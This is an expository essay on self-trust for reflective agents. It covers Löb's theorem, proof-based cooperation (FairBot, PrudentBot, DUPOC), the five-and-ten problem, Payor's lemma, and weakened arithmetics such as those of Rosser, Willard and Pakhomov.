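Some researchers try to make self-trust possible by changing the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer holds. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), for example, looks for axioms about knowledge and belief that don't imply the theorem. The natural first test of such a logic is whether it is consistent.

That test is not enough, because the argument for leaving the button does not use Löb's theorem, contraction or provable provability. The agents' programs must refer to themselves or to copies of themselves, but a program can do this whatever logic it reasons in. If a new logic lets an agent prove □B(n) → B(n) for each n and allows ordinary reasoning by cases, every agent will leave the button. Removing Löb's theorem may prevent the contradiction that would have let us notice this.

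Weaver's proposal to replace provability with assertibility shows that a consistent theory can still prove that false sentences are assertible. Weaver adds an assertibility predicate to a base theory, and the enlarged theory proves that whatever it proves is assertible. If the base theory is consistent, so is the enlarged one, because we can interpret the predicate as applying to every sentence. But suppose the base theory is PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The enlarged theory then proves that every sentence is assertible, including 0 = 1, since an inconsistent PA would prove them all. An agent that acts whenever "this action is safe" is assertible could then take any action, even though its theory is consistent.

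The button will be pressed if the agents' theory is ω-consistent and can check by calculation what each agent does. If every agent left the button unpressed, the theory would prove this of each one while also proving that some agent presses it, which would make the theory ω-inconsistent. But an ω-consistent theory can still prove false sentences of more complicated kinds, so an agent whose goals involve such sentences needs a theory whose theorems about them are true.

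## Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma as tools for choosing and cooperating

A parent cannot approve an equal successor because it cannot prove □x → x when x is a claim about what the successor's actions achieve. The same conditional is easy to prove when x describes something the agent does once it has proved x. For example, a program might search for a proof in T of the sentence x, "this program rings the bell", and ring the bell if it finds one. We can prove □x → x in T from the program's code, without assuming that T is sound, because if a proof of x exists, the program will find it and ring the bell. By Löb's theorem, T then proves x, so the search succeeds and the bell rings.

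If the program rings the bell only when it finds a proof of x, then x is equivalent to □x, so x is the kind of sentence Henkin asked about. A reversed program stays silent if it proves that it stays silent, and rings the bell otherwise. By the same argument, it stays silent. Each program takes the action it tries to prove it will take, and never its default action.

Abram Demski describes the general recipe in *Comparing Payor & Löb*. We pick a desirable x, arrange for belief in x to bring x about, and make sure the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, the agent then believes x, which brings x about. A commenter on the post warns that the recipe works just as well for an undesirable x, where it amounts to "harmful fatalism". Similarly, depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

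### FairBot

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 2. In the version discussed here, each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it chooses.

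A program can cooperate safely by cooperating only with opponents whose code is identical to its own. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot. They object that two CliqueBots written slightly differently defect against each other, although they have the same policy. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

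FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If its opponent always defects, it finds no such proof and defects. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Mutual defection also looks coherent, because each program's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's.

Suppose two FairBots are written differently. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

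1. PA proves □B → A and □A → B, because this is how the two programs work.
2. PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both sentences contains everything needed for a proof of each.
3. PA therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A and B.

Each FairBot finds its proof, so both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this, in an unpublished draft. It is still the standard worked example of applying Löb's theorem in game theory, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives it again in an appendix.

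The outcome is cooperation rather than defection because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but defects by default. The argument needs the premise that if a statement is provable, then it is true, and the programs' definitions satisfy this premise only for cooperation.

If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so no program can get more than 2 from a game with FairBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) states that a pair of FairBots is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

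The two FairBots do not need to use the same theory. One could search for proofs in PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent. These theories contradict each other, but both contain PA, which is enough for the argument above, so each program finds the proof it needs. The second FairBot, however, cannot rely on its proofs. Suppose its opponent cooperates exactly if PA is inconsistent. The opponent will defect, but the second FairBot's theory proves that the opponent will cooperate, so this FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

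### PrudentBot and the strength of its theory

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, whatever its opponent does. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake, because FairBot could defect and earn 3 while CooperateBot still cooperated. They argue that many things resemble CooperateBot. Their example is a cold virus, which could in principle mutate and make its host much sicker but almost certainly won't. People don't feel obliged to spread the virus in return.

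PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating only if two conditions hold. PA must prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and the slightly stronger theory PA+Con (PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent) must prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | both cooperate | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |
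| **PrudentBot** | only CooperateBot cooperates | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |

PrudentBot needs the stronger theory because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires the consistency of PA, which PA+Con can prove but PA cannot. PA can also verify that PA+Con proves FairBot defects against DefectBot. So when PrudentBot meets FairBot, PA proves the same pair of conditionals as for two FairBots, and they cooperate by Löb's theorem. If PrudentBot checked both conditions in PA, it could not prove that a copy of itself defects against DefectBot, and the two copies would defect against each other.

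The strength of the theory matters even more against other opponents. For each number K, Barasz and colleagues define a program called WaitFairBot, which cooperates only if PA is consistent, PA stays consistent after we add its consistency as an axiom, and so on for K + 1 levels. A theory that assumes fewer levels cannot prove that WaitFairBot cooperates. All the programs in the table are modal agents, whose choices depend only on what is provable about their opponent's behaviour. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

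An algorithm can work out what any two modal agents do against each other, using the same methods that decide which formulas GL proves. No modal agent is best, because for any two that behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. One such agent is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

Barasz and colleagues study players that exchange source code with perfect reliability and can search through proofs of any length. They do not claim that rational players will cooperate in practice.

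### Proofs of limited length

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Suppose it reads only proofs of at most k characters. It could verify that DefectBot defects if k were 1,000,000,000, but not if k were 10, because no proof of this fits into ten characters.

Löb's theorem does not automatically apply to such a search. For any fixed k, PA can prove "if x has a proof of at most k characters, then x" by checking every text of that length. If one of these texts proves x, then PA proves x, and if none does, the conditional is trivially true. If Löb's theorem applied here unchanged, PA would therefore prove every x. The theorem doesn't carry over because the steps of its proof lengthen the derivations, so a sentence can be provable without having a proof of at most k characters.

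Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, proved a version that keeps track of these lengths. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give a simpler form of it. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be the length of proof that the search can reach. The conditions are:

- f is increasing and a computer can calculate it.
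- For all k above some number, T proves "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)".
- f(k) eventually stays above some fixed positive multiple of the logarithm of k.
- Expanding and checking a proof takes time at most proportional to the proof's length.

Then there is a threshold above which p(k) is true for every k, and T proves this.

The logarithm comes from the space needed to write down k. T proves the general statement once, in a proof of fixed length. To apply it to a particular k, we have to write that k into the proof, which takes about 30 binary digits when k is a billion. A search limit that grows more slowly than the logarithm of k would eventually be too short to reach the proof. The theorem allows the limit to be much smaller than k. But it only guarantees that a threshold exists, so a designer who wants to use the theorem still has to calculate the threshold.

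Critch and colleagues call the limited version of FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". If k is large enough, two DUPOCs cooperate. In several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, and about 95 per cent guessed that they would defect. Most expected a regress in which one program must prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on until the search runs out. The proof avoids this regress by using a self-referential sentence like L, which roughly means "if the programs can verify this sentence, they cooperate".

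CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. But two CUPODs with a large enough k defect against each other. Each one defects if it proves that the other will, so if "both defect" is provable, both defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, "both defect" is therefore provable. The bell program stays silent for the same reason, but here there are two players, and both would have preferred the default.

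Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for organisations that let each other inspect their rules. Two companies have reason to allow inspection if each will cooperate once it is confident that the other will. But inspection could leave them worse off if they cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. The comparison is suggestive, though the theorem assumes that both sides follow fixed rules and reason about them without error.

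Programs can cooperate without being certain what their opponent will do. In a randomised version of DUPOC, each program cooperates with probability q if it finds an ordinary proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q. For a large enough k and q of at least 0.5, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q is 0.9.

A more practical worry is search time, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof if a program tries every text in alphabetical order. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, and if the designers put the right proof first, both programs find it at once. Programs can also cooperate without using proofs. The 2022 note on compatibility includes a program that simulates its opponent but, with a small probability, cooperates without running the simulation. When two such programs meet, the chain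 of simulations eventually ends and both cooperate.

CIMCIC, another program that Critch and colleagues study, cooperates under a weaker condition, which is that it proves "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Löb's theorem again shows that two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, because a proof that both cooperate would yield a proof of this conditional, which would make both cooperate. The conditional is closer to how people think about a choice, because it connects an action with its result. But in ordinary logic a conditional is also true whenever its first half is false, so "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" is true of any agent that does not cooperate, and an agent that compares its options by proving such conditionals can go badly wrong.

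### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant's agent chooses between five dollars and ten. T contains the agent's source code and a description of its world, in which its payoff is the amount it takes. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five, I get u, and if I take the ten, I get v", with u greater than v. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. The rule looks sensible because the agent takes the five only if it proves that the five is better.

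Let x be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0". T can reason as follows:

1. Suppose x is provable. The agent then finds the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the five.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of x is true.
4. It does not take the ten, so the second half of x is true as well, because its condition is false.
5. Hence x is true.

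T has now proved □x → x. By Löb's theorem, T proves x, so the agent finds the proof and takes the five. If the agent's search has a time limit, the bounded theorem gives the same result once the limit is long enough, but an agent with a very short limit would have taken the ten.

Unlike the agents in the procrastination paradox, this agent acts on a true theorem, x, and T can be sound. The mistake is to use "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0" as information about what taking the ten would be worth. The sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and the agent doesn't take the ten because it has proved the sentence.

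If we had written the rule the other way round, so that the agent takes the ten if it finds a proof that the ten is better and takes the five otherwise, the same argument would lead it to take the ten. The outcome depends on an arbitrary choice in the program, and a designer facing a more complicated decision would not know in advance which version to write.

The usual repair is the chicken rule. Before comparing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. *question issue with the 5 10 problem* gives the version for this case, in which the agent takes the ten if it proves that it takes the five.

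This blocks the argument at step 2. Even assuming that x is provable, T can no longer prove that the agent takes the five, because the agent might first find a proof that it will not take the ten, and would then take the ten. A consistent T cannot prove x at all. T proves that taking the ten pays 10, so if it also proved "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0", it would prove that the agent does not take the ten. Under the chicken rule, the agent would find this proof and take the ten. T could prove that too, which would be a contradiction. With a time limit, the search for a proof that the agent will not take the ten has to run a little longer than the search for x, because that proof adds a few lines to the proof of x.

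The agent never carries out this threat if its theory is sound, because a sound theory never proves that the agent won't take an action that it then takes. But the rule is odd as an account of good decisions. It works by keeping the agent from knowing its choice before making it, and it doesn't explain what would happen if the agent took an action that it will not take.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes removing the agent's own source code from the axioms it reasons with. Step 2 then fails because the agent cannot deduce what it would do on finding a proof. A commenter points out that this restores a barrier between the agent and the rest of the world. The change would also stop FairBot from cooperating with its copy, because the proof that they cooperate needs both programs' source code.

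The same commenter prefers a different rule. For each action, the agent finds the highest amount u for which it can prove "if I take this action, I get at least u", and then takes the action with the highest u. A proof of x does no harm under this rule, because the agent can also prove that taking the ten pays at least 10, and it uses the higher bound. The rule has the chicken rule built in. If T proved that the agent won't take the five, it would also prove "if the agent takes the five, it gets at least a million", because the condition would be false. The agent would then take the five, contradicting the proof. So if T is consistent, it doesn't prove that the agent won't take the five, and the agent takes the ten.

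Demski turns Löb's theorem into a general method of choice that is essentially this procedure. For each action, the agent searches for what it can prove on the assumption that it takes that action. It then takes the action with the best result.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a result related to Löb's theorem that has a much shorter proof. Payor's lemma is the rule that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x. Löb's theorem applies when x follows from belief in x, while Payor's lemma applies when x follows from trust about x, which is the belief that if x is provable, then x is true.

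The proof uses necessitation and a property called monotonicity: if T proves a → b, then T also proves □a → □b.

| Line | Sentence | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | a truth of logic |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | monotonicity on line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | necessitation on line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

Applying Löb's theorem to line 4 would finish the proof. Payor's proof instead applies necessitation to line 4 and uses the assumption a second time, so it needs neither provable provability nor the self-referential sentence L. It does not use contraction either, because the assumption it uses twice is a theorem.

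Monotonicity follows from necessitation and distribution, but is weaker than distribution. "Has probability at least 0.9" is monotonic, because a sentence is never more probable than one that follows from it. But it does not satisfy distribution, since x → y and x can each have probability 0.9 while y has only 0.8. This is one reason why *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* looks for a version of the lemma for probabilistic belief.

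Payor's lemma holds in every diagram of worlds and arrows, while Löb's formula needs transitive arrows and no infinite chains. Suppose the lemma's assumption is true at every world, but x is false at some world u. Then □(□x → x) must be false at u, so an arrow leads from u to a world v where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, □(□x → x) must be false there too, so an arrow leads from v to a world w where x is false. But □x is true at v, so x is true at w, which is a contradiction.

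Payor's lemma therefore holds even in the single world with an arrow to itself, where Löb's theorem fails. The lemma assumes that if the agent trusts itself about x, then x is true. The agent does trust itself about x in this world, so if x is false, the assumption is false too.

When □ means provability in T, Payor's lemma and Löb's theorem apply to exactly the same sentences, because trust in x is then equivalent to belief in x, which makes their assumptions equivalent. The lemma therefore proves nothing about arithmetic that Löb's theorem could not, but it is still useful for shortening proofs and for working with other meanings of □.

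### Three agents and a well

Andrew Critch used the lemma to prove that a group of agents cooperates. Suppose three households, A, B and C, can build a well if all of them pay. We also write A for the sentence "household A pays", and likewise for B and C, and let E be "A and B and C", meaning that everyone pays. Each household reasons in its own theory, which contains PA. For any sentence X, □X means that all three theories prove X.

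Each household pays if its own theory proves □E → E. That is, it pays if it can verify that everyone would pay once everyone had verified that everyone pays. This resembles an assurance contract, in which people promise to contribute if enough others do.

If □(□E → E) is true, all three theories prove □E → E, so every household pays and E is true. PA can verify this from the three rules, so it proves:

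□(□E → E) → E

This is the assumption of Payor's lemma with E in place of x. The box satisfies necessitation and monotonicity because each of the three theories contains PA. The lemma therefore gives E, so all three households pay.

The proof can also be put in words. If everyone pays, then the group is trustworthy, meaning that it pays if it verifies that it will pay. So if the group can verify that it pays, it can verify that it is trustworthy. Under the households' rules, a group that verifies its own trustworthiness pays. The group therefore pays if it verifies that it pays, so it is trustworthy. Because we have just proved this, the group can verify it, and therefore everyone pays.

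Critch estimates that this route takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem. The 18 lines include the proof of the theorem, so an agent that already has it in its library would save less. For agents that search for proofs only up to a certain length, a shorter argument could lower the limit at which they start to cooperate. Critch suggested a form the bounded lemma might take but did not work out the proof lengths.

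Whether one household can pay while another refuses depends on the theories they reason in. If all three use the same sound theory T, this cannot happen. A household pays only if T proves □E → E. By Löb's theorem, T then also proves E, and since T is sound, everyone pays. This proof that paying is safe needs Löb's theorem, although the cooperation itself does not.

The guarantee can fail when the theories differ. Suppose C never pays, A reasons in PA+Con, and B reasons in PA. PA proves from C's program that E is false. If all three theories proved E, PA would prove both E and its negation, which A's consistency axiom rules out. A can therefore prove that □E is false, which makes □E → E vacuously true. A pays, and the well is never built. B keeps its money because it cannot prove that PA is consistent.

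Payor also wanted agents to cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it. He did not think the argument for FairBot captured this well, so his *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* gives several alternatives. In one, agent A cooperates if and only if it proves A → B ("if I cooperate, so does B"), and agent B cooperates if it proves that A cooperates.

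A cooperates only on the basis of a proof, and T can verify that such a proof exists, so T proves A → □A. B's rule gives □A → B, so T also proves A → B. A therefore cooperates, and because T can now prove A, B cooperates too. Payor notes that this argument depends on knowing that A never cooperates for reasons B cannot verify. The step to A → □A also uses provable provability, which Payor's lemma avoids. In a later edit to the post, he added that the constructions may be closer to Löb's theorem than he had first thought.

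### Demski's comparison

Demski's main complaint about agreements based on Löb's theorem is that they are fragile. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, he argues that the difference between using PA and using a slightly stronger theory can "make or break cooperation", especially when agents use the general method of choosing the action with the best provable result. An agent that is nearly certain that both theories are sound should not care much which it uses.

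The results of Barasz and colleagues support this only for some agents. Two plain FairBots cooperate even when their theories contradict each other. But PrudentBot can no longer cooperate with its copy if it checks its second condition in PA instead of PA+Con, and no fixed level of strength is enough against WaitFairBot. The more an agent has to prove about what its opponent would do in other situations, the more it depends on proofs that something is *not* provable, and these proofs require assumptions about consistency. The well example shows that Payor's lemma does not remove the problem as long as □ means provability.

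Demski's hope for the lemma depends on replacing provability with probability. Löb's theorem makes trust in x equivalent to belief in x, which seems wrong for uncertain beliefs. Someone can think their judgement about tomorrow's weather is very probably accurate and still consider rain unlikely. An argument for cooperation that relies on this equivalence will not carry over to agents with such beliefs.

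The rule that the three households follow is a fixed strategy for a game in which somebody has already defined "cooperate". An agent in an unfamiliar situation would need a decision procedure to work out for itself which outcome to aim for and who else belongs to the group. Löb's theorem has a corresponding general procedure, but Demski could not find a convincing counterpart for Payor's lemma. The procedure he built by analogy appears closely related to the Löb-based one for provability. That connection depends on Löb's theorem, however, so it would not hold for probabilities. He also doubts that his version generalises the strategy in Critch's example. *Payor's Lemma*, a forum wiki entry last edited in May 2026, still describes the lemma as a proposed alternative that would allow cooperation under uncertainty "if it works out".

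Demski has lost interest in using Löb's theorem to get tiling results directly, because he thinks results about probabilistic agents can be strong enough and use constructions that look less suspicious. He still expects this kind of reasoning to matter for tiling, because he expects the important results to involve coordination and cooperation. When a plan takes several generations of agents to carry out, each agent has reason to do its share only if the others will do theirs, and none can act on another's behalf. He is optimistic about replacing Löb's theorem with Payor's lemma for this kind of coordination.

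## Changing the arithmetic or the definition of proof

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three conditions on □ and a sentence that refers to its own provability. One way to seek self-trust is to weaken one of these conditions, either by reasoning in a weaker arithmetic or by changing what counts as a proof. Löb's theorem can then fail, and some of the resulting theories prove their own consistency. But a parent needs the whole soundness schema to rely on everything its successor proves, and that schema causes problems even where Löb's theorem fails.

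### A contradiction without Löb's theorem

Suppose T proves □x → x for every x and satisfies necessitation. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence K equivalent to "K is not provable".

| Line | Sentence | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K ↔ ¬□K | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □K → K | soundness schema |
| 3 | ¬□K | lines 1 and 2: if K were provable, it would be true, and so not provable |
| 4 | K | lines 1 and 3 |
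| 5 | □K | necessitation on line 4; this contradicts line 3 |

The argument doesn't use distribution or provable provability, so weakening those two conditions cannot give us an agent that trusts all its own conclusions. It might give us one that trusts some of them.

In 1960, David Kaplan and Richard Montague published an argument of this kind about knowledge, now known as the knower paradox. Montague gave a version with necessitation in 1963. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow, 2023) states both as theorems about PA with an added predicate for knowledge. Montague concluded that if we treat necessity as a property of sentences, we must give up "virtually all of modal logic" (quoted in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, 2012).

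*Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) attributes the inconsistency to the assumption that the knower knows its own truthfulness. Dropping that assumption makes the theory consistent, even if we keep the principle that whatever the knower knows is true. Similarly, PA is sound but cannot prove that it is. This remedy doesn't help a parent agent, because the agent needs the dropped assumption.

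We could restrict necessitation instead. *A new modal liar* (Parent 2016) cites Dean's objection that Montague's use of the rule is contentious. But when □ means provability, necessitation only requires that we can check a proof we have. To keep the whole schema, we have to let □ cover fewer theorems than the theory proves, as T+1 does, which leads back to the descending hierarchy.

K is the statement that no number codes a proof of K. If a calculation can recognise proofs, K is a Π1 statement, like "the door stays shut for ever". So a consistent theory cannot trust all its own proofs of Π1 statements, even under an unusual definition of proof. The procrastination argument does not need Löb's theorem either, so a sound theory cannot trust all its own proofs that somebody will press the button later. Goals with a fixed deadline are the best remaining candidates for trust.

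### From consistency to truth

Let x be a statement that a calculation can settle, such as "the door is shut at every step up to 1,000" in a world the agent can simulate. We can try to get from "the successor proved x" to x as follows:

1. If x is false, the calculation shows this, so ¬x is provable.
2. x and ¬x are not both provable.
3. So if x is provable, x is true.

Step 1 is the completeness of simple calculations, which PA can prove, and step 2 is consistency. Together they give the parent the trust it needs for any goal with a deadline.

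With the ordinary □, the same argument covers Π1 statements, because a single counterexample refutes a false one. This is why T plus the axiom that T is consistent proves, for each Π1 statement, that if T proves it, it is true. *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2023) uses this fact, and Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories relied on it. But T cannot prove all of these implications itself, as K shows. Therefore, if we redefine proof so that T proves step 2 about itself, step 1 must fail for some Π1 statements.

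Step 2 has to cover every statement the successor might prove, and some provable "consistency" statements cover far less. Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, describes a definition by Andrzej Mostowski that counts every ordinary proof except a proof of 0 ≠ 0. T trivially proves that 0 ≠ 0 is not provable in this sense. It still cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable, because 0 = 1 is a different sentence. A proof that a disastrous action is safe would also still count. Mostowski's definition violates distribution, which would otherwise make every sentence provable if any contradiction were.

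The conclusions about parents and successors in this section extend theorems by the logicians who built the theories below. Those logicians were not writing about tiling and do not claim these conclusions.

### Rosser's definition of proof

J. Barkley Rosser introduced a more useful definition of provability to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. A sentence x is Rosser-provable if some number codes a proof of x and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬x. If T is consistent, the same sentences are provable under both the standard definition and Rosser's, because T never proves both x and ¬x, but what T can prove about provability changes.

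Suppose m codes a proof that 0 and 1 differ. Any proof of 0 = 1 with a code above m then does not count. PA can check that no number up to m codes a proof of 0 = 1, so PA proves that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable. But PA does not prove 0 = 1, so Löb's theorem fails for this □.

No Rosser predicate can satisfy both distribution and provable provability, since Gödel's second theorem would then apply. Distribution can fail because proofs of x → y and x may each come before any proof of their negations, while the combined proof of y has a larger code and comes after a proof of ¬y. Reordering the proofs can secure either property, but then the other fails. Kurahashi built three predicates that show how much consistency T can prove in such cases. All three hold for every true simple calculation.

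| Predicate | Main conditions it keeps | What T proves about it |
|---|---|---|
| First | distribution | no sentence is provable together with its negation |
| Second | distribution, and the step from "for every n, A(n)" to each A(n) | the same, but only for each sentence separately |
| Third | provable provability, the same step to each A(n), and monotonicity | 0 ≠ 0 is not provable |

The deadline argument needs the first. With it, PA proves in a single theorem that every simple calculation provable in the new sense is true. Kurahashi credits this observation to the paper's referee.

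In the two-register example, A0 now writes m and n only after finding a proof, in this new sense, that their sum is 8 and their product is 12. A1, which has the same theory and rule, can prove for all pairs at once that A0 will never write a wrong pair, so Löb's theorem no longer prevents A1 from approving A0.

The problem with the first predicate is how it orders proofs. It lists T's theorems in the usual order as long as we can assign "true" or "false" to the sentences in a way that respects logic, agrees with every theorem so far, and gives simple calculations their correct values. If this ever became impossible, the list would continue according to the last assignment that worked. To find out whether x is provable in this sense, an agent must therefore check for such an assignment at every stage, and the check includes calculating whether x itself is true. So A0 adds and multiplies the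 two numbers before it writes them, like the earlier version of A0 with a final check.

A1 follows the same rule, so before building A0 it must calculate whether doing so meets the deadline. This requires working out everything A0 will do. A1 has a general proof that A0 is trustworthy, but the rule does not let it act on that proof alone, so the design does not satisfy the Vingean principle in practice. If A1 skipped this calculation, it could build A0 based on the general proof, but A1's parent could no longer approve A1 in this way.

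The check would also take an impractical amount of calculation, because it runs through every code below that of the proof. Even the three symbols "0 = 1" have the code 2250 in the coding used earlier.

We could instead add trust in Rosser proofs to T as a new set of axioms. Kogure and Kurahashi explain that the strength of these axioms depends on the chosen order of proofs. For some orders the axioms are equivalent to the ordinary soundness schema, and for others they do not even imply that T is consistent. Two agents with the same theorems could therefore deserve different amounts of trust by this standard, merely because they list their proofs in a different order.

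### Willard's self-verifying theories

Dan Willard keeps a natural definition of proof and weakens the arithmetic. Since 1993, Willard has studied theories that include an axiom of the form "these axioms, together with this one, are consistent". Such an axiom usually makes a theory inconsistent. *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (Willard, 2013) avoids this by dropping the assumption that multiplication is total, which means that any two numbers have a product. The theory can still state that x × y = z, but it cannot prove that such a z exists for every x and y.

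This limits how fast numbers can grow. Starting from 2, doubling ten times gives 2,048, while squaring ten times gives 2^1024, which has 309 digits. Self-referential arguments about proofs need codes that grow like repeated squaring.

Whether a theory can verify its own consistency also depends on the definition of proof. Willard's main systems can do so for semantic tableaux. To prove x with a tableau, we suppose ¬x and split it into cases until every case contains a contradiction. Ordinary proofs also let us prove a lemma and use it later. Willard's theory can allow lemmas that make a single claim about all numbers or about some number, but it cannot verify its consistency if the lemmas may be one level more complex. To verify its consistency for ordinary proofs with no limit on lemmas, a theory of this kind has to drop even the axiom that every number has a successor. *A Detailed Examination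 of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) describes a variant that keeps multiplication total by using another style of proof, in which proofs can be exponentially longer than tableaux.

Separately from its self-consistency axiom, the theory can include an axiom for each Π1 statement saying that if a chosen theory A proves the statement, it is true. A can be, for instance, PA written in Willard's language. With that choice, a parent using these axioms can approve a successor that reasons in PA and wants to keep a door shut forever, at least if the successor chooses from a finite list of actions. Neither theory contains the other, because the parent's theory proves that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, and PA proves that products always exist, which the parent's theory does not prove.

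Approving an equal successor is harder. The parent knows that their shared theory is consistent, but step 1 of the argument from consistency to truth requires every false calculation to have a refutation. That refutation may be far longer than the statement it refutes, and the theory has no general way to prove that a number large enough to code it exists. The five-line argument also still applies, so the theory cannot prove that all its own tableau proofs of Π1 statements have true conclusions. An agent that cannot prove that any two numbers have a product also cannot prove that a multiplication program will always produce an answer.

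### Pakhomov's set theory

Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, goes further and drops the requirement that every number have a successor. This avoids a theorem by Pavel Pudlák, which rules out ordinary self-consistency proofs even in theories too weak to satisfy the Löb conditions, provided they can prove that every number has a successor. Willard had also built theories that avoid Pudlák's theorem, but some of their axioms refer to themselves. Pakhomov's axioms are more natural. Under them, sets with the same members are equal, the members of a set that have a given property form a set, and sets come in levels. For each number, a further axiom guarantees that it exists.

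Any finite selection of these axioms is true in some finite structure. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so the axioms it uses are all true in some finite structure. Every line of the proof is then true in that structure too. No contradiction is true in any structure, so the proof does not end in one. Most of Pakhomov's work goes into showing that the theory can carry out this argument even though it cannot prove that the large structures exist.

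This consistency proof also seems to give a parent reason to trust what its successor proves about calculations. If the successor has proved the result of a calculation, we can choose a finite structure that contains all the numbers involved. The calculation has the same result there as in the real world, so the successor's claim is true. If the details work out, two agents with this theory could trust each other's ordinary proofs about goals with a deadline without repeating the calculations. That would be better than anything Rosser's definition offers.

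This trust does not extend to endless goals. A proof that the door stays shut forever shows only that it stays shut for as long as the finite structure lasts, and the theory cannot prove that there is always a longer structure. Parametric polymorphism has a similar limit, since a successor's proof guarantees only a limited number of steps. But an agent with Tκ has all of PA, while an agent with Pakhomov's theory cannot even prove that every step has a next one and so would reason poorly about a world that continues indefinitely.

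### Artemov's proof that PA is consistent

Sergei Artemov (2026) keeps the arithmetic and the definition of proof, but argues in *Provability of Consistency* that logicians have been using the wrong statement of consistency. In PA, "for every x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1" also covers the extra elements of non-standard models, which code no real proof. Artemov would express consistency as an infinite list of statements: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on.

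Artemov proves such a list with a selector proof, which is a program that takes a number n and writes a PA proof of the nth statement, together with a single PA proof that the program always succeeds. Given a derivation d, the program first finds how complex the sentences in d are. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity. The program uses the definition for that complexity to show that the axioms in d are true and that each rule preserves truth. Since 0 = 1 is false, d does not prove it.

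One objection is that the two-case argument from Weaver's puzzle gives a much simpler selector, which would work even if PA were inconsistent. Artemov agrees that this is not a real consistency proof, and asks for an informal argument that is convincing on its own and that the formal proof then mirrors. Deciding whether an argument is convincing requires a judgement that cannot be made within PA. Artemov replies that defenders of the usual view need such a judgement too, because they have to dismiss Rosser's consistency statement as contrived.

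That fairly defends the proof as mathematics, but it does not help an agent that reasons only in PA. Both selectors give the agent the same theorem, that every statement on the list is provable, and the quality that distinguishes Artemov's selector lies outside PA.

In *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Willard (2020) considers Artemov's exceptions compatible with his own and says that neither his nor Artemov's are full-scale exceptions to Gödel's theorem. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently observed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA plus the usual consistency axiom. Artemov accepts this. He also accepts that Gödel's theorem still rules out selector proofs in PA whose individual proofs all draw on the same finite set of PA's axioms.

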